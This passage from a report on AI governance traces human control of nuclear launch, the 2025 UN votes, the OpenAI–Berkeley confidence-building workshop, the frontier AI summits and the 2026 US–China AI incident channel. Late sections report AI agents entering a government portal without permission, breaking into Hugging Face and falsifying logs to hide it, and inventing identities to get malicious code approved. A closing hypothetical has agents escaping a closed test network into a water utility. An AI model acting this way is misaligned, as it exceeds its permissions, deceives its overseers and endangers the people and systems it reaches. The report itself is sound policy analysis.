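If he is broadly right, the states that least need the pledge can make it most easily. The United States gave up almost nothing by making it in 2024, as in 2022.

The pledge still has some value, partly because a country gets much of the benefit by keeping it, even if rivals don't believe it and no one checks. A flawed algorithm endangers the country that owns it as well as its enemies, and Horowitz thinks that human control of launch, even as a best practice, could make such an error less likely to lead to nuclear war.

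The timing also helps, because few if any governments have yet put modern AI in charge of anything nuclear, so they have little to dismantle. A public promise is most useful where officials disagree about automation, because those who oppose it can quote the promise. It is hard to tell from outside whether Chinese officials disagree about this, but the 2024 phrase is more useful if they do.

A leaders' statement can lose its force when one of the leaders leaves office, and Biden left two months after this one. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 addresses a separate problem and does not replace a promise about nuclear decisions.

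### The General Assembly votes of 2025

Mexico's diplomats began consultations on the subject in July 2025 and presented a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly's First Committee on 30 October. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), they stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. The United Nations lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other main sponsors. Klare calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command.

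The Assembly resolution demands human control and oversight of the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems won't start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out the policies. Foreign experts could question a published policy and compare it with later conduct, though this would not amount to verification. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

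The committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, list the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China wasn't among the opponents in the committee, so it most likely abstained.

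Bjertén and Varella, who write for a disarmament campaign, see "grave danger" in the nuclear-armed states' votes on the resolution. The danger is real, but the votes are poor evidence of it. Britain and France had already promised human control over a similar range of activities, and the resolution's preamble mentions their promise, so voting against the text did not mean supporting decisions by machines.

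France delivered a joint statement with the United States and Britain explaining their position on several nuclear resolutions. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that the American delegate, speaking separately on 3 November, discussed the test-ban treaty, disarmament verification and radioactive waste but not the AI text. Klare connects the American vote to the Trump administration's wider dislike of international controls on AI, which also led it to oppose that year's general resolution on military AI. This can't explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the general resolution. They probably objected to something in the nuclear text.

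The most likely candidate is its language on disarmament. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times, and the preamble adds that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for getting rid of the weapons. By Depp's account, governments without nuclear weapons disliked the Declaration's nuclear measure in 2023 because it seemed to accept that some countries have them. Mexico's wording avoids that problem, and over a hundred countries supported it. But it also commits the nuclear powers to a goal they don't share in practice, and it has lost their support.

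Countries without nuclear weapons also disagreed over the text. Egypt voted for it but complained that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland also voted for it, but abstained on a paragraph that lists malfunction, intrusion and misleading output among AI's weaknesses. It thought the paragraph confused ordinary digital risks with those of AI and might overstate the danger. It also wanted more on how AI could help prevent nuclear war and on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

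### Russia and the meetings of 2026

Russia is the most important state missing from the recorded promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The Assembly noted promises by China, the United States, France and Britain and urged other states to make similar ones, and Horowitz lists the same four. Russia also voted against the general resolution on military AI, so its vote against the nuclear text may reflect opposition to the UN's role as much as any plan for its own missiles.

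Even a Russian promise in the 2024 wording might not resolve much, because of Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. The American delegate said in November 2025 that Russia had tested it during that year's committee session, while Horowitz reports a dispute over whether it exists. In theory, Russia could leave one near an enemy coast for years. A human would have decided to send it, but the order to explode might come much later, over a link that could fail, and it is unclear which of those moments counts as "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

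The five-yearly conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the obvious place for the nuclear powers and other countries to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. At the 2022 conference, the United States, Britain and France offered their promise of human control for all members to endorse. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the next conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. It therefore produced no agreed commitment on AI or any other subject.

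At the First Committee on 19 October, India's delegate Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like Biden and Xi, he spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. His statement is notable because India has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. On Horowitz's argument, such a country might have been tempted to keep automatic retaliation available, unless it was already confident that its weapons would survive.

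The broadest appeal came from 75 states without nuclear weapons, all members of the treaty that bans them. At the treaty's first review conference, they called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control and warned about AI in command systems. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

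## From military AI to frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

While governments argued over nuclear launch, diplomats were starting to negotiate about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Twenty-eight countries met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the dangers of these models. By the end of May 2024, the G7 had issued a code of conduct, sixteen companies had made promises, and governments had planned a network of state testing institutes. None of these measures was binding. Some of their contents, such as public principles, more testing and information about failures, resemble the 2021 CNAS list. The military proposals may have shaped the diplomacy on frontier AI, but the resemblance could have other causes.

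### What would count as evidence

Whatever the subject, governments that can't agree on binding rules tend to issue a statement of principles and promise further talks. Two such statements will therefore look alike even if the drafters of the second never read the first.

A citation would be much better evidence, such as a frontier AI text that named the Political Declaration or a think-tank report as a source. Shared wording also counts if it is unusual enough. For example, the phrase "for all actions critical to informing and executing" in the February 2023 Declaration almost certainly came from earlier government papers. A word like "appropriate" is not evidence of borrowing, because it appears in almost every non-binding text. Finding the same people on both sides is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone had the chance to carry an idea across, as Horowitz did between CNAS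 and the Pentagon, not that they did so.

A military origin is less likely if a text cites other sources, or if its measures already existed somewhere closer, such as inside the AI companies.

### The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop

The clearest link between military AI and frontier AI is a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The proceedings were published in August 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023). They cover foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. They raise concerns that such models could contribute to accidents, unintended escalation and the spread of weapons, and could interfere with diplomacy.

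The proceedings have 23 named authors, and some participants chose to stay anonymous. Ten of the authors worked for AI companies: five at OpenAI, two each at Anthropic and Hugging Face, and one at Microsoft. Michael Depp and Bill Drexel came from CNAS, and Margarita Konaev and Andrew Lohn from CSET. Lohn had co-written RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war. Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Alexa Wehsener had already written together about confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command. Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's frequent co-author, commented on drafts. As with the think-tank proposals of 2018 to 2020, no named author worked for a Chinese or Russian institution.

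Shoker and colleagues quote Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement, and take their account of how AI could start an unwanted conflict from a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn. They also suggest that governments add the new measures to existing commitments such as the Political Declaration. In a summary of the work, Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023) say they hope to extend Horowitz and Scharre's discussion of military systems to AI in both civilian and military use. So the military idea did reach people working on frontier AI inside the companies, though this doesn't show whether it went from there to governments.

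### What the workshop proposed

The first measure was a crisis hotline, which would help a government find out who or what had caused an alarming event. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the need with Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but he trusted the cruiser's Aegis system more than his own judgement and didn't pass on his view. Faster and less transparent software would make such mistakes harder to sort out.

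Workshop participants acknowledged that a hotline might fail. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military believed such measures put it at a disadvantage, while another thought Chinese officers mainly wanted to avoid blame for a mistake. The participants concluded that the two sides probably need a shared view of the risks before a hotline is much use, and hoped that joint exercises and incident reports would create that shared view. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without such preparation, but they had just been through the Cuban Missile Crisis.

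Incident sharing came closest to the CNAS proposal, but it also changed the most. Horowitz and Scharre had imagined two militaries reporting to each other about machines at sea and in the air. Workshop participants imagined a database of security incidents involving foundation models, perhaps run by a body like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. They couldn't say what would count as an incident. Testing might show that a model could manipulate its users or help to design a biochemical agent, or somebody might use an ordinary model to produce disinformation on a large scale. Other people can notice the disinformation, but if a company doesn't disclose what it found in testing, nobody else may learn of it.

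The third measure was to publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming. A card reveals little that would help a competitor copy the model. Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for military systems to cover the risk that operators would rely on the system too much, so that outsiders could better interpret an accident. They cite the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon used in combat.

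A rival would learn more from a public card than from the Political Declaration, which calls only for a state's own defence personnel to be able to audit a system. But outsiders can't easily check a card, because companies often describe the base model and release a version with further safety training. Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or hide what a base model can do.

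The fourth measure, content provenance, responds to forgery. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has developed a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and edits. Watermarks, which are signals hidden in an AI model's output, are easier to defeat, since compressing an image can remove some of them. An attacker can also add a watermark to genuine material, which could make a real order look fake. Some governments may also not want their material to be traceable. Still, a state can start marking its own diplomatic messages without a rival's agreement, while a hotline needs both sides to take part.

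The fifth measure combined joint red teaming with table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. As a precedent, Shoker and colleagues cite Locked Shields, a NATO centre's yearly cyber exercise, which drew over two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. That exercise is for allies, but they suggest that competitors could hold exercises in unofficial Track II talks. They also think UNIDIR could host a red-teaming exercise for the countries discussing autonomous weapons.

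Finally, companies could share datasets and evaluations, particularly collections of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. This would most help small companies that can't afford many outside testers. American export rules restrict some technical information about weapons, so many companies test only with material the rules don't cover. Refusals also work only against dangers that someone has already identified.

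This last proposal partly answers Imbrie and Kania's worry about improving a rival's weapons. Shoker and colleagues argue that a model's performance and its safety are largely separate lines of research, so companies can share safety research while withholding performance research. The argument is more convincing for training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents than for military software, where teaching a targeting system to recognise tanks in fog also makes it a better weapon.

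Shoker and colleagues also discuss having governments publish how they test and approve AI systems, or at least name the officials responsible, though this step is not on their list of six. They cite the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as an example. CNAS had proposed much the same in 2021, and this idea changed less than any other in the proceedings when it moved from the military setting.

### When companies have to do the notifying

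The 1972 naval agreement worked partly because the people who knew what had happened in an incident worked for the government that had to explain it. With frontier AI, the company usually learns of an incident first and may be the only one that knows about it.

Suppose a customer of a company in country A sets up an AI agent to look for weak points in its own network. Because of a configuration error, the agent probes the computers of a port in country B overnight. B's security service sees what looks like an attack from A and calls A's government on a hotline. It is Saturday, and the officer who answers knows nothing about the probing. The company has logs that would show it was a mistake, but they contain the customer's private data, and the company's lawyers want to read them first. Although the hotline works, B gets no explanation until Tuesday. To explain sooner, A would need a rule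 requiring the company to tell its own government quickly, and an official who can understand the logs.

Companies also have more reason than navies to keep incidents private. Two navies that exchange reports of a collision reveal little, because both already know about it, whereas a company that reports a failure tells its customers and competitors something they didn't know. Shoker and colleagues list intellectual property and user privacy among the obstacles, and suggest borrowing remedies from other industries, such as anonymous reports, non-disclosure agreements and a trusted third party. These would help companies learn from each other, but would be less useful in a crisis, when the other government wants to know whose system was involved.

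A company also can't make promises on behalf of a state. If OpenAI told Chinese officials that a strange event was an accident, they would still want to hear it from Washington, and might wonder whether Washington had asked OpenAI to say so. Notification by companies can add facts to communication between governments but can't replace it.

On the other hand, companies publish information that armed forces would keep secret. Chinese officials can download a system card as easily as American officials can. If the aim is to let rivals see how carefully each side tests its systems, company publications may do this better than the Declaration's promise of "appropriate information".

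### Vice President Harris's announcements, 1 November 2023

The United States presented its military and civilian AI efforts together on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the Declaration, which 31 governments had joined, third among four main initiatives. The others were an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a draft policy on the government's own use of AI, and more than $200 million in philanthropic commitments from ten foundations. A separate list of additional actions included a hackathon against fraudulent phone calls that use AI voices, a call on all nations to support standards for labelling government-produced and AI-generated content, and plans for a pledge on government use of AI with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries.

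The list shows that the same administration, and to some extent the same politician, promoted both kinds of agreement, but the details suggest that the civilian steps did not come from the military one. According to the White House, the new institute would put into practice an existing civilian framework for managing AI risks. The call for content standards resembles the workshop's fourth measure, but the White House traced it to voluntary promises by 15 AI companies and to President Biden's executive order of 30 October. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Harris, in her London speech, cited AI-powered cyberattacks and manipulation as reasons for new international rules, whereas CNAS had been motivated by the risk of accidental war.

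### The Bletchley Declaration

The table compares the five main products of frontier AI diplomacy in this period.

| Text or meeting | Legal status | China's part | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Voluntary guidance for organisations | None, not a G7 member | None. Voluntary reports since 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Non-binding statement | Took part | None. Encourages developers to be transparent |
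| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Talks without an agreement | Took part | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | One Chinese company signed | A published safety framework, with more detail for home governments "as appropriate" |
| Network of AI safety institutes, May 2024 | Statement of intent | None | None. Members may share information |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists China, along with the United States, India and the European Union, among those represented. The declaration describes possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse of the most capable models or loss of control over them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It encourages developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It doesn't mention military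 AI or commit its signatories to notify one another of anything.

The membership also points to separate origins. By 1 November, only 11 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States, had endorsed the Political Declaration. The other endorsing states, such as Albania, Iceland and Malawi, weren't at the summit. If British diplomats had built on the American military text, they would probably have started with the governments that had accepted it.

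China's participation is the most interesting similarity. China endorsed The Hague's brief call to action on military AI but later declined the more detailed blueprint from the REAIM meeting in Seoul in September 2024. On frontier AI, it joined the general statement at Bletchley, nine months after The Hague, but none of the government texts from the separate Seoul summit that Britain and South Korea led in May 2024. The parallel reflects how China treats this kind of text, but it isn't evidence that one process copied the other.

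On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies, but not China. All ten countries except South Korea had endorsed the Political Declaration, an overlap easily explained by their alliances with the United States. The governments planned to test models before and after release and, where they safely could, to share results "with other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed". A confidence-building measure would instead inform the governments most likely to misread an accident, whether or not the model was deployed in their countries.

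### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 had issued its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. The code offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations, so it doesn't bind companies or the seven governments. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the code's eleven actions, which include public reporting, information sharing, security controls and content provenance. Several of the eleven match the workshop's measures.

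Inflection AI, one of the companies, gave an explanation at the time. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says that the code builds on existing commitments "like those made at the White House in July". AI companies had made those commitments to the Biden administration, and the workshop proceedings, published in August, also mention them. Shoker and colleagues write that their call for joint red teaming was in "(coincidental) alignment" with an event that the administration had already announced. They were the people best placed to claim influence, so it is reasonable to believe them when they call the match a coincidence.

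The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting system for the code on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. Each report describes how the organisation manages risk, and the OECD publishes it in full under the organisation's name. In May 2026, the OECD introduced a simpler form for small companies and invited organisations to update their reports every year (OECD, 2026).

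This reporting is more regular than anything the Political Declaration's endorsing states have published. But the reports cover practices, so a company can submit a good one without mentioning that its model recently misbehaved. The reports are also voluntary. The yearly naval reviews were useful because officers brought specific complaints and the other side had to answer them.

### The Seoul company commitments

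On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, that set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company couldn't bring the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

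A promise not to build something is closer to arms control than to confidence-building, even when companies make it voluntarily and set the limits themselves. Only the two nuclear measures on the CNAS list went that far for AI. The most distinctive part of the commitments is therefore unlikely to have come from the military proposals.

The companies' own policies are a better precedent for the Seoul commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that company frameworks share capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting development. METR published this comparison three months after the Seoul summit, so it doesn't by itself establish whether the policies or the commitments came first. But the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish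 safety policies* records that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies for the Bletchley summit, about half a year before Seoul. All six later signed the Seoul commitments, counting Google's signature as DeepMind's.

The companies also promised to work towards sharing information, to have outsiders test their models, to report capabilities and limits publicly, and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. These promises at least partly cover four of the workshop's six measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made the promises and had staff at the workshop, so the workshop could have encouraged them. Since the companies were already doing much of this, it is just as possible that their staff brought the ideas to the workshop.

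Companies should share details they can't publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". In a dangerous situation, Zhipu.ai would therefore tell the Chinese government and OpenAI would tell the US government. No company promised to tell a foreign government, and neither government promised to pass the information on.

### The network of safety institutes

At the same Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety, built around government institutes like those Britain and the United States founded in November 2023. Members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, and exchange or jointly create tests and datasets. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains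 the full statement. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets through the institutes, but China signed neither statement.

Of all the official products, this one comes closest to what the workshop proposed, since it includes incident monitoring as well as shared datasets and evaluations. Its language of "openness, transparency, and reciprocity" would also suit a naval agreement. But the leaders' declaration cites Bletchley, the Hiroshima code, the OECD's AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI, and does not mention the Political Declaration, although the United States had issued it and South Korea, the summit's host, was preparing to host REAIM. The leaders were concerned with "commercially and publicly available AI systems", so their declaration largely left out armed forces.

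The network was fragile in the same way as the Political Declaration, because it depended on what each government wanted its institute to do. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023).

### Company practice and summit habits

Industry self-regulation explains most of the content of these texts. Companies were already testing models, publishing system cards and working on watermarks, both for commercial reasons and to persuade governments that strict laws weren't needed. Governments then collected these practices into codes. Shoker and colleagues don't claim to have invented the measures they propose, and they acknowledge that officials and companies were already developing some of them as consumer protections. They compare system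 cards to documentation in aerospace and medicine, and incident sharing to practice in aviation and health care. An official at Seoul looking for a model for reporting failures could have found one in any of these fields without drawing on Cold War naval precedents.

Ordinary summit practice explains much of the form of these agreements. Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, and Britain, which had created its own summit, both wanted a result. A host with only a few months to get many governments to agree usually ends up with a nonbinding declaration and a promise to meet again. The Declaration of February 2023 took the same form partly because the State Department also released it at a summit.

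Neither explanation rules out some influence through the people involved. The workshop gave staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a vocabulary of confidence-building that they could have used with governments, but the official texts never use the term. The clearest later borrowing was from frontier AI to military AI. In March 2024, Shoker, Reddie and two co-authors urged the states endorsing the Political Declaration to share evaluations and red-teaming results, methods that AI companies had developed for their own models.

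The hotline was the only measure from the workshop that no official text adopted. It was also the only one that companies could not have supplied, because a hotline has to connect two governments that distrust each other.

### The Geneva talks, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, for the government talks on AI that Biden and Xi had agreed to in California in November 2023. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation represented the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and bodies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The statement lists neither country's defence ministry, so the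 officials who would have to handle an incident between two drones apparently did not attend.

The talks on shared AI risks ended without a joint statement or any decisions, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, the Chinese wanted the UN to lead on global rules and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions, which by then included export controls on advanced chips.

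RSIS (2024) thought it impossible to separate such talks fully from the rest of the relationship. The American and Soviet navies came close in 1980, when they held their review despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but they had a narrow subject and a signed agreement to apply. The delegations in Geneva had only the topic of "AI risk and safety", which each side could define as it liked. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed China's topics as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern".

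The best textual evidence for a link to confidence-building is the American statement that the two countries needed "open lines of communication" on AI risk to manage their competition responsibly. A hotline has the same purpose, and this statement is closer to the Cold War idea than any other official statement on frontier AI in this period. But the Biden administration used the phrase throughout its China policy, from trade to Taiwan, and neither government's account mentions the think-tank proposals or the Political Declaration. The talks did not produce an open line either. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and Washington announced a channel for AI incidents that September.

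## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Such a crisis line was the one measure from the 2023 workshop that frontier AI diplomacy had until then left out. As of 4 December, there was no public sign that the channel was open or that the dialogue had held its next meeting.

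### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The United States and China held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after their inconclusive Geneva talks in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

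Talks restarted with President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a week earlier that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold one.

Over the following months, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision) repeatedly acted in ways their developers hadn't intended. In June an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal without permission, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. In August it emerged that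 an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code.

The two leaders agreed to talk in May, before these incidents, so the incidents can't explain that decision. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists an earlier article on whether Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, was bringing the two sides back to talks. The incidents may explain why a general dialogue turned into a plan for an alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the plan to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and left out chip export controls. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

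China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

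### The two accounts of the agreement

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China's State Council published its own the next day.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
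| Its subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, "for SI incidents" | Agreed, "for AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The two governments' sentences match so closely that negotiators probably settled them together, which did not happen after Geneva. The main difference is the name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text did not. The difference hardly matters in itself, but it suggests that defining an "incident" will take some work.

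The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

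The same month, Finland and Norway launched a wider call for control of frontier models, which neither the United States nor China had joined at its launch. Controlling models is closer to arms control. Under the channel, both powers can build what they like and are expected only to warn each other when something goes wrong, which makes it much easier for them to accept. But the channel does little for anyone else. Australia, whose portal the OpenAI agent entered, is not a party to it.

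### Whether the November exchange took place

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, officials were expected to work out the channel's details in Shenzhen.

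Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology "always under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which quotes Xinhua. Trump told the summit that AI needed care, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Neither side published details of the channel.

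The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

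The agreement Bessent described also has less support than the 2024 wording, which both governments stood by. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent didn't say whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an officer could approve a week of bombing and leave the software to pick each target. The agreement is unwritten and China has not confirmed it, so it rests on Bessent's summary of a conversation.

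The record of the dialogue is less clear. On 21 November United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and that their teams were already settling the agenda and who would attend. Three days later a caption to an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as due in November. No announcement followed. In early December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

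A quiet meeting on the 27th is possible, but Chinese ministries were promptly announcing other talks with the Americans. A farm trade working group first met on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced the meeting on the 25th, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI exchange was most likely delayed. Officials could also claim that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was the exchange, since the September text didn't say who had to take part. United Daily News gave a looser deadline, the fourth quarter of the year, which would allow a session around the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

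### What a working channel needs

Experts who spoke to VOA described several steps, most of which have to happen inside each country before the two governments can use a channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first need to require its main AI developers to report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about.

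China has no comprehensive AI law, though it said in May that it was speeding up work on one. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, researchers reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been collecting information from a map app. Tencent said it found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of third-party models.

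The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and different thresholds would produce very different channels. Chan expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources was a likely trigger.

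As an invented example, suppose AI agents from one country get into computers in the other 200 times a year and do serious damage twice. Reporting every entry would mean about four alerts a week, and the channel's staff may stop treating them as urgent. If only serious damage were reported, there would be about two alerts a year, usually after the victim had noticed. A better threshold might be entry into a short list of systems, such as hospitals, power and water, even if it does no damage.

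Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions, and would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should learn quickly of anything involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

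### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. On a Monday evening in November, a Chinese laboratory is testing 40 copies of an agent on a closed network. Someone has set up the network wrongly, and the agents find a way onto the internet. At 21:00 in Beijing, which is 08:00 in Ohio, several of them log in to a maintenance computer at an Ohio water company to look for a software tool they need for their task. An engineer notices an hour later and shuts down all 40 copies at 22:10.

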